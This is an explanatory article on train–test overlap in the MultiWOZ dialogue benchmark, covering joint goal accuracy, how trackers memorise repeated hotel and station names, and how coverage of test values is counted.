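# Train–test overlap in benchmarks: repeated slot values in MultiWOZ and how they inflate scores

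## Dialogue state tracking, MultiWOZ and what a test set is meant to measure

Train–test overlap is any material that appears in both the training set and the test set of a machine-learning benchmark, from whole examples down to single values such as a name or a time. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with known answers, which researchers use to compare systems. Developers fit a model to the training set and then score it on the test set, which they keep out of training so that the score measures how well the model handles new cases. Overlap makes the score a less reliable measure of this, because a model can get shared material right by memorizing it.

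MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,400 written conversations about visiting Cambridge, England, is a well-documented case of train–test overlap. Its conversations differ from one another, but nearly all the hotels, stations and times in the test set also occur in the training set. Researchers use MultiWOZ mainly to test dialogue state tracking, a task in which such names and times make up much of the answer.

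### A train booking, turn by turn

A booking assistant has to turn what a user types into something a database can search. Dialogue state tracking (DST) is the task of recording, after each user turn, everything the user has settled on so far. This record, called the dialogue state, lists slots and their values in a fixed form. A slot is a field within a domain, or topic. In the trains domain, for example, the destination slot might have the value "cambridge".

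Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, reprint a MultiWOZ conversation that shows the task well. The user wants a train that reaches Birmingham New Street by 16:15. The system asks for the day, and the user answers Friday, leaving from Cambridge. The system offers the 13:01, the user books it for three people, asks about Queens' College, and says goodbye. A correct tracker would build up this state:

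| User turn | New information | Dialogue state after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | destination, latest arrival | train-destination = birmingham new street; train-arriveby = 16:15 |
| 2 | day, departure | as after turn 1, plus train-day = friday; train-departure = cambridge |
| 3 | number of travellers | as after turn 2, plus train-people = 3 |
| 4 | a sight to visit | as after turn 3, plus attraction-name = queens' college |
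| 5 | none | as after turn 4 |

The day of travel is a closed slot, which takes one of a few fixed values. The name of an attraction is an open slot, which has no fixed list of values, and a tracker generally has to find the value in the conversation. The division is partly a convention. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) treated most slots with fewer than 50 different training values as closed. This makes the train's destination a closed slot, although a real traveller could name any town with a station.

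### Joint goal accuracy

The usual score for DST is joint goal accuracy (JGA), the share of turns for which every slot in the predicted state is correct. Write B for the correct state at a turn, B′ for the tracker's state, and T for the number of turns. Then

JGA = (number of turns at which B′ = B) / T.

JGA gives no partial credit for a state that is only partly correct. Suppose a tracker gets the whole booking right except that it records the arrival time as 16:00 at turn 1 and never corrects it. Its five states contain 23 values, and 18 are right, but its JGA is 0% because every state includes the wrong time. If it had corrected the time at turn 3, turns 3, 4 and 5 would count and its JGA would be 60%. A tracker whose only mistake is to record two travellers at turn 3, and never correct it, scores 40%.

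In practice, trackers rarely recover from a wrong state. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, ran a tracker called SOM-DST on 999 MultiWOZ test dialogues and found that the final state was wrong in 642. The first wrong turn was mostly near the beginning, and in only 59 of the 642 did the state become correct again at any point before the end. Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, separated new mistakes from inherited ones for the same tracker. SOM-DST handled the new information correctly in 6,084 of 7,368 turns (83%), but its full state matched the reference in only 3,912, a JGA of 53%.

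Both papers call JGA too harsh and propose gentler scores. Slot accuracy, the older alternative, has a worse defect. It averages over all 30 slots that researchers normally score, and most of these are empty at any moment, so Dey and colleagues calculate that a tracker that predicts nothing gets about 81%. JGA has remained the main score, and a single value can affect it greatly. Whether a tracker misreads one hotel name or happens to recall it can determine whether every later turn is scored as correct.

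### The making of MultiWOZ

Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) hired 1,249 crowd workers and collected the *MultiWOZ* conversations by the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which one person plays the user and another plays the machine. For each dialogue, a program first drew a random goal from the slots and values in a database of Cambridge venues and trains, then turned it into plain instructions. One sample goal calls for a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, for three people and five nights from Monday, and then a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area, or a British one if there is none. Some goals were designed to begin with a request that the database could not meet, so that the user would have to change plans.

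The worker playing the user saw the goal a piece at a time. The worker playing the system, the "wizard", entered the user's wishes in a web form, which searched the database, and then wrote a reply from the results. The contents of the form doubled as the label for the dialogue state. (More than two workers could in fact contribute to one dialogue, each reading the earlier turns before carrying on.)

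This produced 10,438 dialogues, 7,032 of which cover more than one domain. Budzianowski and colleagues then split them at random into a training set of 8,438, a validation set of 1,000 for tuning, and a test set of 1,000. The validation and test sets include only dialogues in which the user achieved the whole goal.

A random split keeps whole dialogues separate, but not the slot values inside them, and the database behind these dialogues is small. *GlobalWoZ* (2021), a multilingual extension of MultiWOZ, lists 110 restaurants, 33 hotels, 79 attractions and 2,828 trains in the database. *Slot Self-Attentive Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) counts 3,381 training dialogues that involve hotels, which is about 100 per hotel.

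Suppose that each dialogue naming a hotel picks one of the 33 with equal chance. The probability that a particular hotel never appears in *n* such training dialogues is (32/33)ⁿ, which is under 5% for *n* = 100 and less than one in a trillion for *n* = 1,000. Real choices are less even, so a hotel that few users ask for is more likely to be missing from the training set. But a value that is rare in training is also rare in the test set, because both sets are drawn from the same distribution, so few test turns depend on it.

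The long list of trains adds little variety to the slot values, because the slots record stations, days and times, which recur from train to train. In *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021) found only 13 train destinations, with "cambridge" accounting for about half of the train dialogues. This skew, known as entity bias, makes the most common value a good guess before the tracker has processed any of the dialogue. Times vary more. In *MultiWOZ 2.1*, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) counted 203 different entries for train departure times in the training set. Even so, Nekvinda and Dušek found that every slot-value pair in the test set also appeared in the training set.

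Later versions of MultiWOZ addressed a different problem, its many wrong labels. For version 2.1, Eric and colleagues changed over 32% of the state labels, across 40% of the turns, and for version 2.2, Zang and colleagues fixed further errors in 17.3% of the utterances. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on labels for what each utterance does, such as informing or requesting, and on phrases like "same area" that refer to an earlier value. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) started from version 2.1 and corrected only its validation and test labels.

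These repairs matter for JGA, since one wrong label can cause a correct prediction to be marked wrong, but they don't reduce the value overlap. A hotel that appears in both the training and test sets still appears in both after its test label is corrected. Merging variant spellings, as version 2.1 did, should if anything make more values match. Soltau, Shafran and colleagues (2022), in *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)*, still found substantial overlap in version 2.1, and most of the trackers they tried did far worse after they replaced the values.

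### What held-out testing assumes

*Experimental Design for Bathymetry Editing* (2020), a paper on machine learning for sea-floor depth data, explains that a random split relies on training and test examples being independent draws from the same distribution. If they are, the error on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the error on new examples from that distribution.

A test set is not independent of the training set when related examples are split between them. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) gives the example of proteins with closely related sequences. A random split puts some members of a protein family in the training set and others in the test set, so the score is too high. The paper's remedy is to keep each family entirely in one set.

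The assumption of a single distribution fails when the cases a system handles in use differ from the ones its developers collected, which can happen even when the sources look alike. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with fresh samples on seven language tasks. The fresh samples differed only modestly from the original data, for example tweets from the following day or articles from another newspaper. Results were consistently better on the random splits. In one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, a model made about 80% fewer errors than random guessing on the random split, but only 45% fewer on new text.

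Whether MultiWOZ meets this standard depends on how the tracker will be used. The random split is a reasonable sample of the dialogues a tracker would handle if it served visitors to Cambridge from the same database, except that unsuccessful dialogues are excluded. But if the tracker should work in any town, all 10,438 dialogues belong to one family, much like the related proteins, and no random split of them can show how well it handles a hotel it has never seen. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of testing practice, notes that the split determines which kind of generalisation a test measures, and that no single splitting method suits every purpose.

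### Three levels of overlap

Research on large language models faces a form of the same problem, called contamination, because developers train the models on vast collections of text that may contain the tests themselves. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) distinguish three levels of contamination in *When Benchmarks Leak*, a paper on correcting for it while a model is answering.

At the exact level, the training data contain copies of test items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, came across a plain case: at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, was sitting in one of the training datasets of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. (Its developers have since fixed this.)

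At the semantic level, the training data contain a reworded version of a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues give an example from a programming benchmark, where a test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list into one plain list. The training text contained another program for the same task, with different variable names and a different method. Their definition is somewhat wider than paraphrase, since it includes any training item from which a model can learn enough to solve the test item.

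At the domain level, the training data and the test items merely come from the same source, or nearly the same one. Chai and colleagues give the example of two random splits of a single benchmark, which is how MultiWOZ was made. Overlap at this level includes shared phrasing, shared types of request, and value overlap, where the dialogues differ but the slot values are the same. MultiWOZ also has overlap close to the semantic level, because 174 of its 1,000 test goals recur in the training or validation set, so different people wrote dialogues for the same goal.

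Experiments by Chai and colleagues give some reason to put a common source on the same scale as outright copying. They trained three language models on general instructions mixed with leaked benchmark items, each appearing three times, and compared them with models that had seen no leaked items. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. On the leaked items, accuracy rose by 42 to 69 points for TruthfulQA and 24 to 44 for MMLU. On items from the same benchmark that were not in the training data, it rose by 31 to 59 points for TruthfulQA but only 7 to 12 for MMLU. A plausible reason for the gap is that MMLU's questions, which cover subjects as different as law and chemistry, have less in common with each other than TruthfulQA's questions about popular errors.

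A real gain in ability could also produce the same rise. To distinguish the two explanations, Spiesberger and colleagues added a related benchmark as a control. They trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the untouched half. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, stayed flat. The control is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it from the start, but the results are consistent with a gain specific to MuSR.

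The word "contamination" fits the third level badly when developers openly train a tracker on MultiWOZ. If two random splits of one benchmark count as contamination, then so does almost every benchmark with its own training set, and the whole purpose of training is to learn what the training and test sets share. The third level is still useful for separating two kinds of shared material. Some of it, such as how people ask for a train, will help a tracker anywhere, while the names of 33 Cambridge hotels will help it only in Cambridge. The MultiWOZ labels mark every such name, so researchers can count the repeated ones and replace them with others.

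## How values seen in training raise a test score

A repeated value helps a tracker only if the tracker can produce or recognise it without relying on how the user mentioned it. This depends on whether the tracker fills a slot by picking a value from a list, copying it from the dialogue, or generating it word by word.

### Lists, copying and generation

A tracker that picks from a list compares every candidate value for a slot with the dialogue and outputs the best match. Xu and Hu (2018), in *An End-to-end Approach for Handling Unknown Slot Values in Dialogue State Tracking*, point out that such a tracker cannot output a value missing from its list, even if the user states it clearly. This limitation barely lowers scores on MultiWOZ, because a list built from the dataset contains nearly every answer in the test set. Heck, van Niekerk and colleagues (2020), in *TripPy*, compare published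 scores for two versions of one tracker. The version that used lists for every slot reached a JGA of 53.3%, compared with 40.4% for the version that only copied values from the dialogue. Overlap may not explain the whole gap, since a list also helps when the user says "inexpensive" and the label is "cheap".

TripPy works by copying. For each slot, a component called a slot gate classifies the turn as containing no new value, no user preference, or a value to copy from the user's words, from something the system has just offered, or from another slot. Yes-or-no slots skip the copying. To copy from the user's words, TripPy estimates how likely each word is to start the value and how likely it is to end it, then takes the text from the most likely start to the most likely end.

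TripPy therefore can't output "cambridge" if Cambridge has not come up in the dialogue. But a familiar value can make both steps easier. The gate may react to a known station name, and the start and end probabilities may favour words that were values in training over whatever follows "i want to go to". TripPy is therefore more likely to miss an unfamiliar name than to replace it with another. Heck and colleagues found that TripPy detected a value much more reliably once the training data contained about 50 examples of it. Unseen values did no worse than other rare ones, though many were times of day, which have a fixed format and are easy to spot.

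TRADE, a tracker that Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, combines copying with generation. For each word of a value it computes two probability distributions, one over its whole vocabulary and one over the words of the dialogue, and mixes them:

P(word) = g × P_vocabulary(word) + (1 − g) × P_dialogue(word)

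The model also learns the weight g, which is between 0 and 1. As an example with invented figures, suppose the user asks for New York, and the dialogue distribution correctly gives "new" a probability of 0.9, while the vocabulary distribution gives "cambridge" 0.8. If g is 0.6, "cambridge" gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and "new" gets about 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the model outputs "cambridge" even though its copying half found the right word.

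SimpleTOD has no separate copying step. Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, took a small version of the language model GPT-2 and trained it to continue the text of a dialogue with the dialogue state, also written as text. The model predicts each word from all the words before it:

P(state | dialogue) = P(word 1 | dialogue) × P(word 2 | dialogue, word 1) × …

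The model reached a joint goal accuracy (JGA) of 55.76%, the best published result at the time. The formula doesn't require a value to occur in the dialogue, so after the words "train destination", the model can give a high probability to any station it saw in training. In *Know Thy Strengths*, Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021) checked how often three similar generators produced names that weren't in the dialogue. On the ordinary test set, about 5% of the generated names were absent from the dialogue. After the researchers scrambled the letters of the names, the share rose to 19–32%.

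### Recalling a familiar value in a familiar context

A tracker can fit its training data by learning values instead of the phrases around them. Xu and Hu give the example of DSTC2, an older set of restaurant dialogues in which "italian" appears almost 500 times as the user's choice of food. A model can get all of these right by learning that "italian" is a kind of food, without learning much about how people ask for food. It needs the phrasing only when the value is new. In *Robust Dialogue State Tracking with Weak Supervision and Sparse Data* (2022), a successor to the TripPy paper, Heck, Lubis and colleagues also list memorising values in their contexts among the ways a tracker can overfit.

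Song, Zang and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Copy-Mechanism in Dialogue State Tracking*, tested this directly. They built a plain copying tracker and replaced the values of ten MultiWOZ slots, such as hotel names and train destinations, with random strings of letters and spaces. The rest of each sentence stayed the same. They made the replacement in the training set, the test set, both or neither, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed values and wrong ones:

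| Values in training | F1 with original test values | F1 with random test values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Random | 0.36 | 0.88 |

The tracker scored 0.88 when the training and test sets drew on the same random strings, almost as high as its score with real names. So difficulty copying random strings cannot alone explain the fall to 0.44. The tracker did badly when the values were unfamiliar, even though the surrounding words were the same as before.

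The drop in score may not be as large for stronger models. Song and colleagues trained their word representations from scratch, so the tracker had learned nothing about a string that was missing from the training set. A tracker built on a pretrained language model already has some information about New York from the pretraining text.

Soltau and colleagues cite this experiment as an earlier report of memorisation, and their own probe used just such a model. It was a generator built on the pretrained model T5, with a JGA of 55.4% on the original validation set. They exchanged values in its input for other plausible ones:

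| Original value | Input after the exchange | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| cambridge | i want to go to new york | cambridge |
| ely | i want to go to dublin | ely |
| 17:43 | train leaving at 17:41 | 17:43 |
| 19:00 | train leaving at 19:12 | 19:00 |

Each time, the model returned the value that the researchers had removed. The Ely example is better evidence of recall than the Cambridge one, because "cambridge" is the most common destination and the model could have produced it as a guess. Both examples contain the phrase "i want to go to", so that phrase alone can't explain the two different answers. Perhaps other parts of the conversation pointed to the old value, or perhaps the model replaced an unfamiliar value with a similar, familiar one, as the output 17:43 for 17:41 might suggest. Soltau and colleagues give only these four examples and no count, so the probe shows that a tracker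 with a good score can return a different value from the one the user typed, but not how often this happens.

Qian and colleagues give a longer example in which their tracker, built on the language model BART, processed a dialogue where they had renamed the hotel "hotel kings cross". The system described it as a moderately priced four-star guesthouse in the east with wifi and parking, and the user accepted it. The tracker recorded the price, the stars and the booking details correctly, but gave the name as "a and b guest house", which nobody had mentioned. Few of the 33 hotels in the database fit such a description, so a model could learn to predict a name from it. In the same turn, however, the tracker correctly copied "cinelux almaden cinema", another name that the researchers had brought in from outside.

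### Guessing the commonest value

A model needs some cue in the dialogue to recall a value from training, but it can guess the most common value without one. Always answering "cambridge" for the train destination is right about half the time, compared with about 8% if the 13 destinations were equally common. Some closed slots are even more uneven. Qian and colleagues count 10,023 cases of "yes" for whether the hotel should have internet, against 326 of "no" and 9 of "free", so "yes" is right for about 97% of the filled slots.

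SimpleTOD sometimes guesses a slot's value before the user has given one. In one dialogue that Qian and colleagues reprint, the user had so far said only that the train should run on Wednesday. SimpleTOD recorded the day correctly but also added "cambridge" as the destination, although the word had not appeared in the conversation.

JGA penalises this mistake only lightly. The predicted state is wrong from the turn where the tracker adds "cambridge" until the user names a destination. If the user then says Cambridge, the state becomes correct and the mistake doesn't affect the score on later turns. This often happens because the test set has the same skew as the training set, and Qian and colleagues warn that the habit may therefore go unnoticed.

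They don't regard the skew itself as an error in the data. People who use a Cambridge booking service do often travel to Cambridge, and a tracker can reasonably use this to settle an unclear request. The error is recording a destination that the user has not given. The skew also does more harm when the tracker is used in another town, where guessing Cambridge would usually be wrong.

### From single values to the reported score

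How far recall raises a score depends on the coverage, the percentage of test values that also occur in the training set. Write it as a fraction c. Then

observed score = c × (accuracy on seen values) + (1 − c) × (accuracy on unseen values).

Qian and colleagues report that their BART tracker's JGA fell from 56% to 27% when they replaced the names. If we use these figures as the two accuracies, the observed score is 0.97 × 56 + 0.03 × 27 = 55.1% when c = 0.97, and 41.5% when c = 0.5. The tracker is the same in both cases, and only the mix of test values changes.

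High coverage also means that progress on unseen values barely changes the score. At c = 0.97, a tracker that got every unseen value wrong would still score 54.3%, and raising accuracy on unseen values from 27% to 37% would add 0.3 points. Heck and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.28 points between training runs of TripPy that differed only in their random starting point, so a developer could easily mistake such a gain for noise.

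These figures are illustrative. The formula is exact for single values, but JGA scores whole states, which can contain both seen and unseen values. If 97% of values are seen and a state has five independently chosen values, all five are seen in only 0.97⁵ = 86% of such states. With c = 0.86, the same two accuracies give 51.9%. Unseen values therefore affect JGA more than their share of all values suggests.

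JGA also magnifies errors, because every slot has to be right at once. If a state has n filled slots, and a tracker gets each right with probability p independently of the others, the whole state is right with probability pⁿ. For four slots:

| Accuracy per slot | Chance that all four are right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 81% |
| 75% | 32% |

If a tracker's accuracy on each of four slots falls from 95% to 75%, and errors are independent across slots, its JGA falls from about 81% to 32%. If only the two name slots fall to 75% and the two closed slots stay at 95%, JGA is still only 51%. When the test set overlaps with training, memorisation that slightly raises accuracy on each name likewise produces a large gain in JGA.

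Wu and colleagues report a slot accuracy of 96.92% for TRADE, averaged over 30 slots, but a JGA of 48.62%, meaning that the tracker gets fewer than half of the states right. If slot errors were independent, JGA would be about 39% (0.9692³⁰). The actual figure is higher because errors tend to fall in the same turns, as one would expect when a wrong value stays in the state from one turn to the next.

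This difference between the two measures may help explain a disagreement about TripPy. Heck and colleagues replaced most values in the test set with invented ones and found that accuracy held up for most slots, with the train domain as the main exception. They concluded that TripPy handles unseen values well. Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *CoCo*, also replaced values but judged TRADE, SimpleTOD and TripPy "almost equally susceptible" to new ones. Heck and colleagues measured accuracy for each slot separately, while Li and colleagues used JGA, in which errors in a few slots can make many states count as wrong. The replacement values also differed, so the measure is probably not the whole explanation.

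### Why training loss and validation scores miss the problem

During training, a developer watches the loss, which falls as the model's predictions improve. For each word TRADE or SimpleTOD predicts, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct word. If that probability is 0.95, the loss is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05, whether the model took the word from the user's sentence or from memory. TRADE's loss is computed on the mixed distribution, so raising the correct word's probability in either half lowers it.

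When memorization has already made the loss low, training also does little to teach the model to copy words from the dialogue. In a model like SimpleTOD, each training step raises the score of the correct word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Once memorization alone has brought p to 0.98, the increase is only 1/25 of what it was at 0.5.

Values that a model memorises from MultiWOZ's training set also work on the validation and test sets, because all three come from the same random split and contain the same hotels and stations in similar proportions. Validation accuracy therefore doesn't expose the problem. When a model memorises individual training examples, by contrast, its validation accuracy usually levels off or falls, and the developer stops the training there. Li and colleagues found that the three sets also match in which details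 users give together. When users say how many people a restaurant table is for, they often give other details of the restaurant or booking in the same message. The booking time makes up 39.2% of these accompanying details in the training set, 38.9% in the validation set and 37.7% in the test set.

Cho and colleagues tracked this effect during training. They saved copies of TripPy and a BART tracker every quarter of a pass through the training data for the first two passes, then after every full pass. They tested each copy on the ordinary dialogues and on versions with scrambled names, such as "mbadgceir" for "cambridge". JGA on the ordinary dialogues kept rising after the second pass, while success on the scrambled names levelled off or declined.

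They then examined 100 scrambled names that an early copy of each model had got right and the final copy got wrong. In more than 80% of TripPy's cases, the final copy gave no value. After one training pass, TripPy correctly extracted a restaurant called "osdi jkal", but the copy with the best JGA found no restaurant name in the same sentence. The BART tracker sometimes left the slot empty and sometimes garbled the name, for example as "osjkal". Scrambled names are a harder test than real names from another town, but the same models had extracted these ones correctly early in training.

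Developers normally keep the version of a model with the best validation score, as Heck and colleagues did for TripPy. On MultiWOZ, this can lead them to discard a version that handles new names better. A useful change can also appear to make little difference. When Heck and colleagues hid the values in the system's earlier turns to make TripPy rely more on the surrounding words, JGA on the original test set rose only from 54.08% to 54.29%.

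## Deciding which overlap is a fault, and counting it

Overlap in a slot is a fault if the tracker will have to handle new values of that slot in use. Overlap in days of the week is harmless because there are only seven, and the training data can include them all. A tracker may have to handle new hotel names, though, because hotels open and close, and a company may want to use it in another town. Researchers need to decide which slots will take new values before they count the overlap.

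### Which slots take new values

Soltau and colleagues decided which overlap was a fault by choosing which slots to alter. For their challenge on spoken dialogue, they replaced the cities that trains and buses serve, the names of hotels and restaurants, and the times. They don't list days, price ranges or areas of town. One of their reasons was specific to speech. Recognisers often garble names, but a tracker that has memorised "cambridge" may still output it when the transcript is wrong. Recognition errors then seem less harmful than they would with unfamiliar names.

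Even overlap in booking days can be a fault, because MultiWOZ users book by weekday, while real customers also give dates. When Li and colleagues tested trackers on new values, they included booking days such as "april 11th" and parties of 30 to 39 people. If a service has to accept dates, a test that uses only weekdays seen in training does not show whether a tracker can handle dates.

Researchers also disagree about how serious the overlap in MultiWOZ is. Qian and colleagues do not regard the skew towards a few values as an error in the data and would leave better models to handle it. They add that the skew usually helps a model learn when training data are scarce. They also point out that values in the slots for days and numbers of people are almost uniformly distributed, perhaps because they were made up, while kinds of food and types of venue follow real patterns. On this view, evening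 out the food values would make the data reflect Cambridge less accurately.

Nekvinda and Dušek are more critical. They object that, in theory, the split lets a system memorise the whole database and skip the lookups, which they call "a rather unrealistic assumption".

The two positions are compatible, because Qian and colleagues assess how well the data reflects what people ask for, while Nekvinda and Dušek assess how well the split works as a test. Qian and colleagues themselves left the skew in the training data and built a separate test set with new names.

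### A system with one fixed database

The overlap is easiest to defend for a service that will only ever use one unchanging database. In *Learning Knowledge Bases with Parameters for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Madotto, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2020) tried to make a model memorise its database so that it could answer users without looking anything up. They turned training dialogues into templates by replacing names and other details with placeholders. They then searched the database for every set of entries that fitted each template, filled in the placeholders, and trained GPT-2 on the results. For MultiWOZ, 527 templates produced 58,440 dialogues.

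Human judges rated 73% of the details in the model's replies as correct with the extra dialogues, up from 56% without them. DAMD, a conventional system that tracks the dialogue state, got 68%, and human-written replies got 97%. The benefit varied greatly by domain. On a score from 0 to 100 for getting names and details right, the model rose from 15 to 43 for attractions but only from 23.3 to 23.8 for trains. The database has 79 attractions and 2,828 trains, so the number of trains may have limited the gain, although trains also had the fewest templates.

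For a service like this, shared names are not a fault, and a test set drawn from the same database measures what its developers want to know. But users may also ask for things that are not in the database, such as a hotel that has closed or a train to Dublin. The tracker should record these requests as made so that the system can reply that it found no match. If the tracker substitutes a familiar name, the system could make a wrong booking. Users also choose their own times, such as the latest they can arrive.

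Some facts, such as whether a hotel has a free room on Friday, change too often to memorise. A real booking service has to look them up, so a system that relied on memory would miss them. Nekvinda and Dušek note that the MultiWOZ database has no information about availability. The workers who played the system sometimes had instructions to refuse a booking.

Few real databases stay fixed for long. *Disentangling Language and Knowledge in Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Raghu, Gupta and Mausam, 2018) gives the examples of a cinema booking service, whose films change every week, and a restaurant assistant that moves to a new city. Madotto and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs substantial further training whenever the database changes. When they tested their method on SMD, a set of conversations between drivers and an in-car assistant in which each conversation has its own database, they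 had to generate an average of 6,629 training dialogues for each test conversation about the weather.

The decision can also change which system looks better. *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2016) introduced bAbI, a set of artificial restaurant bookings with two test sets. Its creators divided the cuisines and locations in half and built a restaurant database from each half. They used the first database for the training set and an ordinary test set, and the second only for an extra test set. Raghu and colleagues compared their own system, BoSsNet, with an earlier one called Mem2Seq on the full booking task:

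| System | Correct replies, familiar restaurants | Correct replies, new restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Mem2Seq | 97.7% | 75.6% |
| BoSsNet | 97.3% | 91.7% |

The models are about equally good for a fixed database, but BoSsNet is clearly the better choice for a developer who expects new restaurants. Reporting both scores lets readers use the one that fits their case.

### Choosing what to count

Once researchers know which slots matter, they need to choose a unit to count. They can count slot-value pairs, such as "destination = ely", regardless of domain. Adding the domain gives a triple, such as "train-destination = ely", which is new if users in the training set took taxis to Ely but never trains. The whole dialogue state at one turn and the user's whole goal are larger units. Larger units repeat less often, so a test set can have no new values and still have many new states.

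In their paper on the *HyST* tracker, Goel, Paul and Hakkani-Tür (2019) counted the different labels for each slot in the MultiWOZ 2.0 training set. The hotel name had 89 labels, although the database has only 33 hotels. The hotel's area had 24 labels for five parts of town, and the day of a hotel booking had 11. One or two labels per slot may stand for "not mentioned" or "no preference", but most of the excess must come from variant spellings and mistakes.

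The same problem creates test values that only look new. Li and colleagues list the values that occur in the test set of version 2.1 but not in its training set. The foods on the list are "europeon", "brazliian" and "weish". The six hotel names, which include "wankworth house", "alexander b and b" and "the gonville hotel", all look like variants of hotel names in the database. Among the train times, "5:01" and "05:01" appear as separate values.

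Whether to merge such variants depends on the purpose of the count. "wankworth house" should count as Warkworth House if the aim is to find out whether the test includes new hotels, but as a new value if the aim is to find out whether the exact string appeared in a copying tracker's training data. Merging can also wrongly treat two branches of a restaurant chain as one. Heck and colleagues instead handled variants in scoring. They collected the variants of each label from the training set, such as "centre" and "center", and accepted any of them as correct.

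The last choice is whether to count each distinct value once or count every occurrence. To see how much this matters, suppose that 20 test turns have a hotel name in their labels and the training set has 10 different hotel names.

| Hotel name in the test labels | Test turns | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|
| gonville hotel | 12 | yes |
| acorn guest house | 6 | yes |
| alexander b and b | 1 | only as "alexander bed and breakfast" |
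| grand hyatt | 1 | no |

Two of the four distinct names in the test set occur in training, so coverage is 50%. Counting occurrences in the same test set gives 18 out of 20, or 90%. Merging the two spellings of the Alexander raises these figures to 75% and 95%.

Counting occurrences better shows how far overlap can affect a score, because a name that appears in 12 turns affects 12 turns. Counting distinct values shows how varied the evidence is. Here the only result on a new hotel comes from a single turn, which the 90% coverage figure doesn't show. The number of occurrences also depends on whether the researcher counts turns or dialogues. A hotel that the user names early stays in the state until the end, so it counts many times by turn but only once by dialogue.

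Coverage should be reported slot by slot, because an average can hide large differences between them. Days, areas and price ranges bring the average close to 100% even when many names are new. Coverage of a single slot can even be zero. Heck and colleagues also tested their tracker on sim-M, a small set of cinema bookings in which every film title in the test set is new.

### What the MultiWOZ counts show

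Li and colleagues report coverage for seven open slots in version 2.1. In the test set, it ranges from 95.6% for the taxi's departure point to 99.5% for its destination. They don't state whether they counted distinct values or occurrences, but the figure of 99.4% for train destinations must come from occurrences. There are only 13 such destinations, so a single missing one would reduce distinct coverage to 92%.

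Goel and colleagues report the opposite figure, the share of unseen values, for the validation set of version 2.0. Their rates look tiny, at 0.24% for hotel names and 0.72% for train departure times. The reason appears to be that they divided by all turns, including those where the slot is empty. Hotel names are present in only 15.2% of turns, so the rate among those turns is 0.24 / 15.2 = 1.6%, which means coverage of 98.4%. The same conversion brings most of the other slots close to the figures from Li and colleagues:

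| Slot | Li and colleagues, test | Li and colleagues, validation | Goel and colleagues, validation, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| attraction name | 96.2% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| hotel name | 98.4% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| restaurant name | 96.8% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| taxi departure | 95.6% | 98.6% | 95.2% |
| taxi destination | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| train departure | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| train destination | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

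The two validation columns differ by at most 2 points, except for taxi departures. Version 2.1 changed many labels, which could explain the remaining differences. Train departure times have the lowest coverage under this conversion, about 94.6%, but Li and colleagues omit times from their coverage table.

Goel and colleagues also give an overall figure of 2.48%, which they describe as the share of turns whose complete state never occurred in training. It is more likely the share of turns with at least one unseen value, because they conclude from it that a tracker limited to the training values could score at most about 97.5%. That limit makes sense only if the other 2.5% of turns contain a value the tracker cannot produce. The slot rates support this reading, since they add up to 2.87%, and a total slightly above 2.48% is expected if a few turns contain two unseen values.

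Nekvinda and Dušek found no new slot-value pairs in the test set and only 12 new triples. Several choices could explain why this seems to contradict the other two counts. They looked for repeated goals in the validation set as well as the training set, and if they did the same for values, more of them would count as seen. Ignoring the domain also makes more values count as seen, because a time that is new for trains may already have appeared for taxis. They may also have taken the values from the users' goals, which a program wrote without typing errors, instead of from the labels. They don't specify the source or version of the data, so the reason remains uncertain.

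A different formula gives a much lower figure. *An Interpretable Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Framework for Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation* (2022) reports an overlap of 78% for MultiWOZ 2.1 and 15.3% for SMD. Its formula is

overlap = (distinct names in both sets) / (distinct names in either set).

A name that occurs only in training lowers this ratio without affecting the test. In the example with 20 test turns, three of the 11 names are shared after merging, so the overlap is 27%, while coverage is 75% or 95%. The paper also counts names in the system's replies, not in the user's requests. Its 78% therefore doesn't show that 22% of the names in the test are new. The ratio is still useful for comparing datasets, and the low figure for SMD is consistent with each of its conversations having its own database.

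All these methods rely on labels that mark the values. Web-scale training text has no such labels, so researchers search it for shared runs of words instead.

### Repeated goals and familiar combinations

Two dialogues can share many values at once. Nekvinda and Dušek counted 174 repeated test goals, and dialogues with the same goal differ in wording but should end in much the same state. A tracker could then learn that certain values go together and fill in one of them from the others. Counting values one at a time cannot detect this overlap.

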